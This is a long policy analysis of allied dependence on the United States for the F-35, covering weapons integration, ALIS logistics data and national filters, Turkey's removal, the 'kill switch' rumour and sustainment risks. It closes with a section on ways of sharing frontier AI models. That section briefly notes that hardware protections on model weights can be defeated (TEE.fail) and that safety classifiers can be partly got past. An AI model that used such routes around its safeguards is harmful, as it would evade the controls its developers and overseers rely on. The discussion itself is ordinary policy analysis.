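Meteor is the best evidence that dependence harms Britain, because the missile itself is ready. The auditors attribute its delay to the low priority the programme gave it and to too few opportunities to integrate it. With the source code, Britain might have written the software to launch Meteor from its existing aircraft instead of waiting for a place in an American schedule. Italy also wants the missile on its F-35s and could have shared the expense.

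Even then, Britain would have needed laboratories and test aircraft, which the programme office provides, and a way to certify its modified software as safe. It might also have struggled to find programmers to rewrite the weapons software, since the Ministry of Defence already has trouble recruiting enough cyber specialists to protect the F-35's systems. A guaranteed date for integration, with access to test aircraft, would probably have helped Britain more than a copy of the code.

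Meteor is at least five years late against Britain's target, and Block 4 is at least nine years later than the ministry expected in 2013. The upgrade's delay alone could account for all of Meteor's, so we cannot tell from the dates how much Meteor's low priority contributed. The dependence still matters because Britain cannot speed up the work by itself. Pollard promised to accelerate Spear 3 only "where the US controlled programme permits". The programme office has invited Britain to test whether digital models could speed up the integration of its weapons, but Britain cannot start a separate effort if that fails.

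The Ministry of Defence confirmed in May 2026 that Britain would buy StormBreaker, a glide bomb made by the American company RTX, for use until Spear 3 is ready. StormBreaker already works on the F-35B, so it needs no new integration. Its range is shorter than Spear 3's but much longer than Paveway IV's. The purchase shows how control over integration can benefit American manufacturers, as critics of the 2009 refusal had warned. It does not show that anyone delayed Spear 3 to produce that benefit, and Spear 3's own problems are enough to explain why Britain needed a substitute.

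Britain may soon face the same wait with another missile. *UK DIP 2026* (Barton, 2026) reports that Britain has decided to replace Meteor instead of giving it a mid-life upgrade. Meteor could therefore be in service on British F-35s only briefly, and if Britain wants to fit the replacement to the aircraft, it will have to ask the programme for another place in the schedule.

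## Who sees the data that partners' aircraft produce

New software for partners' F-35s comes from the United States, and records of how those aircraft fly and break down go back there. Lockheed Martin designed ALIS, the logistics system, to send these records automatically to a central computer that the company owns in Texas. Several partners objected that this would let Americans watch their air forces. They got more of what they wanted than Britain did in the source code dispute.

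### From the aircraft to Fort Worth

During a flight, the F-35 saves mission and maintenance records on a portable memory device nicknamed the "brick". According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the ground crew put the device in a reader after landing, and the reader copies the maintenance data to the squadron's server. That server sends the data to a national server (most countries have one), which sends them to the Autonomic Logistics Operating Unit, the central computer for the whole fleet. When GAO wrote, Lockheed owned the only such unit in the world. The unit connects to the company's global support system, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

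ALIS also holds records that people enter on the ground, such as pilots' training and flight logs, maintenance work and orders for parts. In 2018 Lockheed wrote to the British Parliament with examples of what it collects and why. The first two columns below are based on that letter, which the House of Commons Defence Committee reprinted in *Unclear for take-off?* (2018). The third column is an inference about what a foreign government could learn from each type of record.

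| Record | Lockheed's stated use | What a foreign government might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and maintenance | Analysing trends | How often aircraft break down and how long repairs take |
| Flight hours and manoeuvres | Estimating service life | How hard a squadron is flying and what it is practising |
| Configuration | Tracking required modifications | Which aircraft have the latest equipment |
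| Predicted faults | Analysing reliability | Which aircraft may soon be out of action |
| Engine use | Replacing parts on time | Changes in the pace of operations |
| Parts orders | Restocking spares | Shortages, or preparations to deploy |
| Requests for technical help | Solving unusual faults | Problems that crews cannot fix alone |

Records of the mission itself are more sensitive. The War Zone's *Foreign F-35 Users Spend Millions To Stop Jet’s Computer From Sharing Their Secrets* lists flight paths, communications, video and the positions of friendly and enemy radars among the data crews may extract after a flight. It is unclear how much of this ever left partners' countries. GAO wrote that all F-35 data go through the central unit, which has a server for classified data, but Lockheed's examples include no mission recordings.

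Maintenance data alone could reveal a good deal about a partner's military plans and readiness. Suppose a partner quietly moves eight F-35s to a foreign base before an air strike. The squadron orders extra engine parts, its flight hours double, and its aircraft turn harder than usual. An analyst in Texas could guess that an operation was near and estimate how many of the eight aircraft were fit to take part.

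A partner fighting alongside the Americans would reveal little through its aircraft's data, because the Americans would already know the plan. The data would matter more if Washington opposed the operation, or if someone stole it. The War Zone noted that Lockheed had F-35 subcontractors in 45 American states, and that testing in 2017 had found that known weaknesses in F-35 networks remained unfixed.

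### The partners' objections

The complaints go back to 2013, when Australia's defence ministry reviewed the security of data in ALIS. Italy objected openly in 2017, when a member of its air force said it wanted to keep sovereignty over some information and avoid "any unnecessary disclosure". Some states also had a legal problem, because their privacy laws protect pilots' training and flight records. The F-35 Joint Program Office told Flight International in 2016 that most partners needed to be able to inspect the data before they could approve ALIS for their national networks.

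The Pentagon was slow to treat this as a fault in the system. In December 2016 the programme office's top civilian, Todd Mellon, ordered staff to list it as a category 1 deficiency, the label for the most serious technical problems. Internal documents that Defense News later obtained described the US services as "ambivalent" about it.

One of those documents recorded that at least two countries had threatened either to leave the programme or to stop sending any data to the United States. The documents did not name the countries, so the newspaper's report, also published by Military Times as *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t* (2019), could not identify them. Vice Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the programme, said that no partner had ever told him this. The threats may have gone to more junior officials, or the document may have exaggerated them. Australia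 and Italy had complained most openly, but that is not evidence that either made such a threat.

The threat to stop sending data was more credible than the threat to quit, though the headline mentions only the second. A partner that left would have put its companies' future contracts at risk, but it could stop the data just by disconnecting a server in its own country. Britain had no comparable option in the source code dispute, because the Americans already held the code.

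### The British inquiry of 2017

The issue reached the British Parliament after The Times published a series of articles on the F-35 in July 2017. One of the newspaper's sources feared that Lockheed could use ALIS to decide "how, when and if the F-35 flies", an early version of the fear of a remote shutdown. The House of Commons Defence Committee opened a short inquiry that September. Its report, *Unclear for take-off?* (2017), shows how hard it was to get a clear answer about who controlled the data.

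Peter Ruddock, the head of Lockheed's British subsidiary, told the committee that Britain had "sovereign ownership" of the ALIS software on its aircraft and carriers. He said Britain could modify the software and, for a period, use it without American support. The company then weakened this assurance in writing, explaining that it still owned the intellectual property and that the US government had an "unlimited rights license" to ALIS's technical data. The licence allowed Washington to use those data for any purpose and to give them to other countries or to Lockheed's competitors. The committee asked whether it covered data about British aircraft.

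Lockheed replied in February 2018 that the licence did not cover British flight records, because it applied only to technical data that the company had to deliver under its contract. Lockheed conceded that its earlier evidence could have been clearer, and added that ALIS had controls that let each country manage how it shared its information.

The Ministry of Defence went further, telling the committee that a partner's sovereign data "is not shared with other partner nations, including the US". That is hard to reconcile with Lockheed's list, because the American-run programme office also uses data from the aircraft to monitor their health. The ministry may have used "sovereign data" to mean only the records that Britain chose to withhold. If so, the assurance was accurate, but Parliament learned very little from it because the ministry did not say which records those were.

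Both replies dealt more with legal rights than with access. An engineer in Texas does not need an unlimited licence to read a British parts order on Lockheed's server. The Pentagon was not sure of its own rights either. In November 2019 its head of acquisition told Congress that the ownership of ALIS data was ambiguous because the data passed through Lockheed's computers. Pentagon officials also told GAO that they had struggled to obtain the ALIS source code from the company.

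### National filters

The remedy was a filter on the national server, the last point on the route that a partner controls. In October 2016 the US government said it intended to pay Lockheed to study a "sovereign data gateway". The gateway would let each country inspect data going to and from the American hub, and block, change or delay anything sensitive. The partner preparing its air strike could then send the parts order at once, remove the pilots' names, and hold back the flight hours until the operation was over.

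Some partners started work on their own filters. Australia planned an interim product that other partners could use as early as 2018, and Italy was developing hardware and software to keep sensitive data from reaching the United States.

On 17 August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed a $26.1 million contract for a permanent version of the filter, called Sovereign Data Management. The War Zone reported that foreign partners paid for all of it, but FlightGlobal reported that they contributed $5.5 million and the US services paid the rest. That is about a fifth of the total, close to the partners' usual share of the programme's common costs. The Americans apparently treated the filter as a shared expense rather than a special request, even though their own services had little interest in it.

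The programme office told FlightGlobal that partners could use the filter to withhold pilots' names and the location and availability of their aircraft. Winter said that Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy had it by June 2019 and that the programme was extending it to operators in the Asia-Pacific. The Pentagon still listed the problem as a category 1 deficiency, and Winter could not say when that would change. But no partner has left over the issue, so the filter was probably enough to defuse the threats.

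The contract called for a system to review and block messages. Military Times reported that a later version, due in 2020, was meant to separate releasable from non-releasable data within every message. Without that ability, a partner whose parts order included an aircraft's location might have to either reveal the location or go without the part.

### What partners still had to send

A partner that blocked all the data from its aircraft would soon harm its own fleet, because the programme office and Lockheed use the data to judge when an aircraft needs maintenance. Without that data, the partner might have to do extra inspections to be sure its aircraft were safe, and Lockheed would find it harder to supply spare parts.

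The partners also depend on one another's records. They share most of their support, including spare parts and major repairs, as GAO explained in June 2026. Certain parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and programme policy requires a complete set of records in ALIS before an aircraft may fly. If Norway sends a pump for repair and it later goes to Britain, British crews need to know how long it has been in use.

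One American base lost 9,262 hours of aircraft availability in the year to September 2019 while it waited for Lockheed to fix problems with ALIS, mainly missing or inaccurate parts records. That was 9 per cent of its possible flying time. Commanders can sometimes let an aircraft fly despite a missing record, but they take on the risk themselves. Faults in ALIS caused these gaps, not national filters, but a partner that withheld the history of its parts would cause similar trouble for itself and for the next country to use those parts.

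The filter therefore protects names, places and timing better than it protects information about the fleet's condition. This is awkward for a government that wants to hide how many of its aircraft can fight, because the shared supply system needs much of the data that would reveal that number.

It was also unclear how long a partner could keep its fleet flying if it stopped exchanging data altogether. By December 2019, the Pentagon had still not worked out how long an F-35 could safely fly without a connection to ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system. Testers disconnected parts of the system for limited periods in 2023 and 2024, and in the second round they cut a squadron's server off from the national one. According to The War Zone, Israel was the only country in 2018 with the right to operate its F-35s completely independently of ALIS if necessary.

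### The slow move to ODIN

The Pentagon announced the switch to ODIN in early 2020. The switch could have reopened the dispute, because American officials wanted to move parts of the system, including the central unit, from physical servers to the cloud. According to GAO, some partners' representatives warned at a planning conference that their governments' security rules would probably not allow a cloud-based system.

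Squadrons have kept their own servers so far. New squadrons in the United States and abroad were to receive a lighter model, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the American test centre. The programme is also developing a new national server, the ODIN Country Kit, to replace the machine that holds the filter. Partners will need the same controls on the new server.

Much of ODIN's software will be the same as that of ALIS. The programme first planned to transfer all of ALIS to the new hardware in a single update, but by 2024 it had decided to spread the transfer over releases every six months. It expected the first release in the summer of 2025 and the second, which was meant to work better when disconnected from the network, in early 2026. In its report on the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E still described ALIS as the system that squadrons used to track maintenance. DOT&E recommended correcting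 the security flaws in ALIS before transferring its software to ODIN.

Lockheed is still central to the work. It received a $47.6 million order for logistics and mission-planning hardware, and the order includes the transition to ODIN, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

There is no public evidence that ODIN has given partners more control over their data than the filters did in 2019. A partner can decide what leaves its national server, but the central unit that receives the data is in the United States. Moving that unit to the cloud would not by itself give partners any say in who reads their records there.

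## Turkey's removal and the argument over American control since 2025

The filters on partners' data addressed mild distrust between governments that still wanted to work together. The United States went much further in July 2019, when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey was a founding partner that planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its companies made about a thousand of the aircraft's parts. Since early 2025, other buyers have worried that Washington could one day act against them too, after their F-35s are in service.

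### Why the United States objected to the S-400

The S-400 is a Russian system of radars and long-range missiles for shooting down aircraft. Turkey began publicly discussing buying it in early 2017. American officials told Turkey it could have the S-400 or the F-35 but not both, according to DefenceTalk's *U.S. Begins Process of ‘Unwinding’ Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019), a reposted Pentagon news story. They repeatedly offered the American Patriot system instead, and also offered to move Turkey to the front of the queue for it.

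The official reason for the removal was that Russia would use the S-400 to spy on the F-35's advanced capabilities, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019). The statement did not explain how, but Russia would probably have relied on radar recordings. Turkish F-35s would have flown near the S-400's radars almost every day, and operators who already knew where an aircraft was could record how strongly it reflected their signals at each distance and angle. If those recordings reached Russia, perhaps through technicians who serviced the system, Russian engineers could work out how best to detect the F-35.

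A radar measures the aircraft from outside, so keeping the source code secret would not have protected the F-35 from the S-400. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, also objected to having the S-400 near places where the programme housed and repaired F-35s.

The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the claim about the S-400 "baseless" and complained that Washington had never answered a proposal for a working group with NATO. The complaint has some merit, since such a group could have examined whether distance or restrictions on the radars' use would reduce the risk. But any safeguard would have depended on Turkey observing it for decades, and the Americans no longer trusted Turkey to do that.

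Politics also affected the decision to remove Turkey. The White House said Turkey's purchase of the S-400 undermined NATO allies' commitment to move away from Russian systems. When reporters asked whether India, which was also buying the S-400, would be treated the same way, a Pentagon official said only that the partnership with India was strong.

### How Washington removed a partner

The United States acted in stages, which gave Turkey time to change its mind. In June 2019 Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, wrote to his Turkish counterpart that F-35 training for Turkish personnel in the United States would stop by 31 July unless Turkey dropped the S-400. Lord told reporters that all of the steps could be reversed, according to the US Department of Defense. Turkey received the first S-400 equipment in July, and on 17 July the United States suspended Turkey from the F-35 programme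 and began formally removing it.

Lord said the other partners were "aligned" with the decision, while Turkey called it unilateral. The two descriptions are compatible, because Washington set the terms and announced the decision, and no other partner publicly opposed it.

Turkey's participation legally ended later. In April 2021 Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, reported that the United States had formally notified Turkey of its removal. The remaining partners had signed an updated version of the 2006 production memorandum that left Turkey out, so they could continue without Turkey's consent to its removal.

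By then Congress had made it hard for a president to reverse the removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year restricted the transfer of F-35 aircraft, technology and support equipment to Turkey unless it met certain conditions. The law bars selling F-35s to Turkey or readmitting it to the programme while it possesses or operates the S-400. Turkey's purchase of the S-400 also brought sanctions under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that penalises major arms deals with Russia.

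Turkey never received the F-35s it had already paid for, and Congress set aside savings from elsewhere in the programme to modify aircraft built for Turkey so that the US Air Force could use them. The exact amount Turkey invested is unclear. The news site Hathalyoum put it at more than $1 billion, and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan said in 2021 that it was $1.4 billion. Either figure is several times Turkey's contribution to development, so most of the money must have gone towards aircraft and other production costs. When asked in July 2019 whether Turkey would get its money back, Lord said only that officials were discussing the aircraft it had bought.

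### The cost of replacing Turkish parts

Turkey's best protection was its place in the supply chain. In April 2019 the programme office expected that removing Turkish suppliers would slow the flow of parts to the three production lines within three months and delay 50 to 75 aircraft over two years (Katz and Bertuca, 2019, *F-35 PEO*).

In July, Lord was more optimistic and expected to move the work out of Turkey by March 2020, at a one-time engineering cost of $500 million to $600 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD*. American companies would take over at first, and companies in other countries could compete for the work later. Lockheed said it would still deliver the 131 aircraft it had promised for 2019.

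The work took much longer than Lord had planned. Turkish companies made 1,005 parts, some of which no one else made, according to Defense News' *Some F-35 suppliers are having trouble delivering parts on schedule*. By 2020 the programme had found a new source for every part, but GAO reported that the new suppliers were not yet producing 15 key parts fast enough. A new supplier has to build tooling, make samples and pass inspections before its parts can go into an aircraft.

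The Pentagon therefore kept buying parts from Turkish companies after expelling Turkey from the program. An American official told GAO that these companies would supply parts for deliveries under the 14th production contract, which ran until about 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*. The official said this would help avoid delays and the extra cost of setting up new suppliers. The separation thus took about three years instead of the eight months Lord had planned.

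Lord's estimate comes to about half a million dollars for each Turkish part, and is about three times what Turkey had paid towards the aircraft's development. Turkish companies stood to lose far more, over $9 billion in projected work during the life of the programme. That figure is revenue rather than profit, but it is at least 15 times the American engineering bill.

### What partnership protected

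Turkey's partner status gave it neither a veto over its removal nor an enforceable claim to the aircraft it had paid for. Its staff had to leave the programme within weeks.

Turkey gained time and some bargaining power from its industrial role. The Americans needed its parts, so Turkish companies kept earning money from them for about three years after the suspension. But the extra contracts did not get the Turkish air force any F-35s.

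This protection should be stronger for partners such as Britain, whose companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce make parts of the aircraft that would be harder to replace than most of Turkey's. But the Turkish case suggests that Washington will accept delay and expense if it considers the security problem serious enough.

The United States could also withdraw support from an ally that already depends on the F-35. This has not happened yet, and Turkey's removal is little guide to the effects, because Turkey had no F-35 squadrons at home at the time.

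### Turkey's possible return

President Donald Trump, whose first administration had expelled Turkey, was publicly discussing a sale by September 2025, when Erdogan visited the White House. During a NATO summit in July 2026, he said he was considering it (McIntyre, 2026, *Can Turkey finally be trusted with America’s premier fighter jet?*). On 1 December, he told reporters that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and that "we're going to get Turkey the F-35s" (Holland and Pamuk, 2026, *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*).

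Turkish officials were more careful. Two days later, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *Defense officials*, the defence ministry said contacts would continue on lifting the sanctions and "fairly resolving issues related to the F-35 program". The ministry did not announce that Turkey would give up the S-400s. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the two sides had discussed where the S-400s might go, and that Trump could decide on the F-35s once Turkey had transferred the system to another country.

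Finding a destination for the S-400s may be difficult. Some reports named the United Arab Emirates, but no government has confirmed this, according to *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026). The UAE also wants F-35s, so taking the S-400s could give it the same problem Turkey is trying to escape. The Greek defence minister said his Saudi counterpart had denied that Saudi Arabia was considering taking the system. Russia would probably have to consent to any transfer. American officials would also have to certify that Turkey no longer possessed the S-400s, and the CAATSA sanctions remain an obstacle, according to the Greek news report *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (Enikos, 2026).

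It is also unclear whether Turkey would return as a partner or only as a buyer. Trump spoke of supplying aircraft, which the United States could do through an ordinary government sale. But Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, told Hegseth on 30 November that Turkey's priorities included rejoining the programme and receiving its original 100 aircraft on the first contract's terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. Because other suppliers now make Turkey's parts and the remaining partners have a memorandum that doesn't include it, Washington could sell Turkey aircraft much more easily than it could restore Turkey's old position.

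### The "kill switch" claim

In early March 2025 the United States abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence support to Ukraine. European newspapers soon asked whether Washington could also disable its allies' F-35s. The strongest version of the rumour was that the aircraft's software contained a hidden function that would let someone in the United States shut it down remotely. The rumour seems to have started on social media without evidence, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

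General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said on 5 March that he had "no indication" that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry went further two days later, saying that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside. It added that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its aircraft or guided missiles in its own defence. Lockheed then emailed journalists to point them to both statements, according to *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* by TWZ (formerly The War Zone). On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program Office said, "There is no kill switch."

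These denials vary in strength as evidence. Belgium and Switzerland do not have the source code, so neither could search it for a hidden command, and Switzerland had not yet received any aircraft. The programme office is better placed to know, but it is an American body that would have every reason to deny a secret function. Refusing to share the code also hurts the United States, because worried allies cannot check it themselves.

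Still, the claim is probably false. No publicly known code, document or incident points to a remote off switch. Such a switch would also be dangerous to its owner. The programme tries to keep the whole fleet on common software, so an enemy that discovered the command might be able to use it against American aircraft too. Using the switch even once against an ally would also badly damage American arms exports. None of this makes a hidden function technically impossible, but anyone who says that one exists needs to produce evidence.

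Trump made the denials harder to believe in March 2025, when he announced the F-47 fighter and said of versions for allies that "we like to tone them down about 10 percent" because someday they might not be allies. He was talking about a different aircraft, and openly selling a weaker version is not the same as hiding a switch in it. But the remark showed allies that he thought of their aircraft as something they might one day use against the United States.

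*The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a personal newsletter, compares the F-35 with Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield terminals had stopped working properly above about 160 km/h, which disrupted their fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX built the network, said that the US military, and ultimately the president, set such limits. Starshield shows that Washington can restrict an ally's equipment remotely, but only because a terminal is useless without the network. An F-35 carries its software on board, so it would still fly if every connection to the United States failed.

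### How long a fleet could fly without American support

The more realistic danger is that the United States would stop supporting the aircraft. "You don't need a 'kill switch'", TWZ editor Tyler Rogoway wrote, because an advanced weapon will "wither away" without support. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the United States could not take control of an F-35 remotely. But she said in Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025) that the aircraft would "quickly be hobbled" if the United States cut off maintenance, spare parts and access to its networks.

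How quickly this happens depends on which kind of support the United States withdraws. The periods below are rough inferences from how the fleet works, and each is for losing one kind of support while the others continue.

| Support withdrawn | Effect on the partner | Likely time before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | No repairs to faulty software and no new weapons | Years |
| New mission data | Aircraft may misidentify new or altered radars | Days or weeks in a war, perhaps years in peacetime |
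| Logistics network | Crews lose parts records and central fault analysis | Probably weeks to months |
| Spare parts and outside repairs | Aircraft stop flying one by one | Weeks to months |
| American munitions | Squadrons run out of some weapons | Depends on stocks, possibly weeks in heavy combat |

Software updates are the least urgent. The US services flew with older software for at least two and a half years while they waited for the delayed version 30R08. A partner's aircraft would keep working without updates, but the partner would fall behind, especially if an enemy found a weakness in the old version.

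Mission data would matter much sooner in a war. Partners could keep loading their existing files, which would remain useful until an enemy changed its radars or brought in new ones. Pettyjohn warned that without updates an F-35 could fly but would be much more likely to be shot down.

Partners remain vulnerable on mission data even when they have their own laboratories. A US Air Force web page quoted by TWZ lists 11 countries, including Britain, Australia and Israel, that may not independently test mission data outside the continental United States. British engineers can write files for British missions, but they do it on an American base, and Washington could deny them access. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman says Britain originally asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and the United States finally refused in 2009. A replacement at home would need test hardware and software tools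 from Lockheed.

A lack of spare parts would probably ground aircraft first. Export rules require many electronic components to stay sealed, so a partner has to send a broken one to an approved facility, often abroad. There may be nobody in the partner's country who knows how to fix it. The stealth coating also needs special equipment. TWZ argues that smuggling in parts would hardly help, because even small ones have to meet very exact tolerances.

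Even with full access to American support, American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44 per cent of the time in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 67 per cent in 2021. At the same rate, a partner with 40 aircraft would have about 18 able to fly on a given day. If a tenth of the working aircraft broke down each week with faults that crews could not repair, 12 would be left after a month and 5 after three months. If only a twentieth broke down each week, about 10 would be left after three months. These breakdown rates are invented. A partner could slow the decline by taking parts from the 22 aircraft already on the ground and by flying less, but flying less would also mean less training for its pilots.

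Munitions vary more from country to country. Britain has its own bombs and short-range air-to-air missiles for the F-35, while a partner that bought only American weapons would depend on what it had in storage. A large stock would last for years in peacetime, but an air force can use up guided weapons very quickly in a major war.

Israel is better protected than any other operator because it has its own software and is exempt from the logistics network. It may also carry out major maintenance itself, but even Israel has to get spare parts from abroad.

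Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks the debate gives the F-35 too much attention. He wrote that dependence on the United States for the aircraft is real, but is not the main problem for a country that also relies on it for targeting, satellite communications, surveillance and munitions. This is persuasive for most of Europe. A British F-35 with perfect mission data would be much less useful if nobody could tell its pilot where the targets were. But these other dependencies do little to reduce the concern about the F-35.

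Cutting off an ally would hurt the United States too. According to TWZ, using the logistics network to ground a country's aircraft would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the fleet. To show that the dependency is mutual, Greg Bagwell, a former senior Royal Air Force officer, pointed out that BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and only 26 per cent in Britain. But with that much American revenue, BAE, one of Britain's most important suppliers, would probably have a great deal to lose in a dispute with Washington.

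### Shortages and a withheld report

If parts for its aircraft arrived late, a partner might not know whether Washington was applying political pressure or whether the cause was the same shortage that keeps American F-35s on the ground. GAO reported in June 2026 that the programme office's new plan to improve readiness would cost $13.7 billion more than previously planned through the 2031 fiscal year. The plan relies on private companies to deliver over $7 billion in additional parts and material, although manufacturers of some key parts are already short of capacity. There is no public evidence that Washington has used shortages to punish an ally, but an ally would find it hard to prove that Washington had done so.

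GAO also found that the programme office had paid Lockheed incentive fees for readiness levels below what the US services required. The Pentagon negotiates these incentives, but partners share the fleet-wide problems that result. The Pentagon has also been slow to act on GAO's criticism. By March 2026 it had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made about the F-35 since 2014.

Soon afterwards, outsiders lost one of their best sources of information. Since 2005, Congress has required a separate annual GAO report on the aircraft's production and modernisation. The Pentagon decided that the 2026 edition, dated 25 June, contained Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not secret but has restricted distribution. GAO could therefore publish only the title, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). Congress's four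 defence committees received the full text.

Luke Pollard, Britain's minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament in September that his department had "not had sight of" the GAO report, according to Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*. British staff in the programme office may well know many of the facts in it, but they belong to the organisation under review, whereas GAO can question the programme's own account. The 2025 edition had reported that all 110 aircraft Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. British members of Parliament could no longer look up whether deliveries had improved.

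### What buyers decided

Very few governments have acted on the fear of American control, and those that turned away from the F-35 usually had other reasons as well.

Canada has been the most important doubter. It had planned to buy 88 aircraft, but began to review the purchase in March 2025, during a trade war with the United States. The defence minister's spokesman said that Canada was not cancelling the contract but needed to do its "homework". It had committed to only the first 16 aircraft. According to National Security Journal, that was still the case in about May 2026, when the Swedish company Saab was trying to win the rest of the business. Canada also kept its place in the shared reprogramming laboratory in Florida, leaving both options open.

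Portugal also said in March 2025 that it was re-examining its choice of a future fighter. It had not committed itself to buying the F-35, so it could easily hesitate. Spain had not committed itself either, and El País reported in August 2025 that the Spanish government had dropped the idea of buying F-35s in favour of European aircraft. The government wanted to spend most of its new defence money in Europe, so industrial policy alone could explain the decision.

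Switzerland's dispute with Washington was over price. The Swiss believed they had agreed a fixed price for 36 aircraft, but in 2025 the United States told them to expect to pay up to $1.3 billion more. In December 2025 the Swiss government said it would keep to the budget voters had approved and buy as many F-35s as that would cover. During the earlier kill switch dispute, the Swiss defence ministry had conceded that full independence would require Switzerland to develop its weapons entirely at home, which the ministry did not consider realistic.

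Denmark had the strongest political reason to leave, since Trump had threatened to take control of Greenland, a Danish territory. Rasmus Jarlov, the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35. Yet that October the Danish government announced it would buy 16 more, for a total of 43. Denmark already had the pilots, hangars and maintenance crews for the aircraft, and a second type of fighter would have needed its own.

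Other allies also kept buying F-35s. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would order 12 F-35As, which can carry American nuclear bombs, and Belgium decided that summer to add 11 aircraft to its order. Demand from the US services should keep the production line busy whatever the allies do. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed proposed a ten-year framework for producing and sustaining 850 American F-35s (Singsit, 2026, *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*).

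The countries that decided against the F-35 or hesitated had few or none on firm order, while those already flying it stayed in the program. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the aircraft. An ally's threat to leave is therefore most believable before it buys, when it also knows least about how the United States will treat it.

The Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, reportedly suggested another option in February 2026, when he told the radio station BNR that it was possible to "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. Jailbreaking a phone means bypassing the manufacturer's restrictions so that the owner can install unapproved software. Tuinman did not explain how the Dutch would do this to a fighter, and he may have meant the remark mainly as reassurance.

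If Dutch engineers got past the aircraft's protections, they might be able to load their own mission data or small programs. They would still lack the source code, so changing how the software sorts radar signals would require long and risky reverse engineering. They would also have to prove, without Lockheed's help, that the altered aircraft was safe to fly, and they would still need a supply of spare parts.

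## How access to frontier AI is divided among allies now, and what has been proposed

An air force that tried to jailbreak its F-35s would at least have the aircraft in its possession. A government that uses a frontier AI model usually reaches it over a network, on computers that an American company controls. The company keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the government receives only the model's answers. Other ways of sharing a model would give the user more control and the owner less.

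### Four ways to share a model

| Form of sharing | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can copy it | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The user can test answers, but only the owner can examine the weights | The owner | The owner | The owner or its government, at once |
| Hosted access with customer adjustment | The same | The user can add training within the owner's limits | The owner, including the adjusted version | The same, and the user also loses its adjustments |
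| Weights on sealed hardware in the customer's country | The user can test answers in private, but cannot read the weights | The owner, and the user where the owner's software allows | The owner, unless the user breaks the hardware's protection | The owner, if the hardware needs regular permission to run |
| Handing over the weights | The user | The user | The user | Nobody, though the owner can withhold new versions |

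Suppose the Danish navy wants an AI model to diagnose faults in its ships. With hosted access, it sends a description of the fault to the model owner's data centre and gets back a diagnosis. It can add instructions and attach manuals, but neither changes the model's weights. The owner can replace the model overnight, and the navy might notice only that the answers had changed. The navy could train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation, but owners usually forbid this.

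Customers normally adjust a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The navy might supply several thousand old fault reports with the correct diagnoses, and the owner's computers would calculate small changes to the weights. The adjusted model would suit the navy better, but the navy could not take it elsewhere, because the changes are useless without the original weights.

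With sealed hardware, the owner encrypts the weights and sends them to a data centre in Denmark, where the chips produce a signed report of the software they are running. If that software is acceptable, the owner releases a key, and the chips decrypt the weights only inside protected memory. The navy's fault reports can stay in Denmark. The navy's independence depends on how long the key lasts. If the key expires every month, the owner can end access by not renewing it, but if it never expires, the navy can run that version until the machines wear out.

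The owner also has to trust the protections built into the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access defeat such protections on widely used chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. A state's intelligence service could presumably do more.

If the owner handed over the weights, Danish engineers could retrain the model, remove its safeguards and make as many copies as they liked. They would still need enough computers to run it, and would find it hard to build the next version without the owner's training data and methods.

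### One model under two names

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, releases one frontier model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only approved applicants can use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable's safeguards limit what it will do in cybersecurity and biology, because a model that can help a power company find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them.

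Much of this limiting happens outside the model, through smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. After an update in June 2026, blocked requests went to a weaker model instead.

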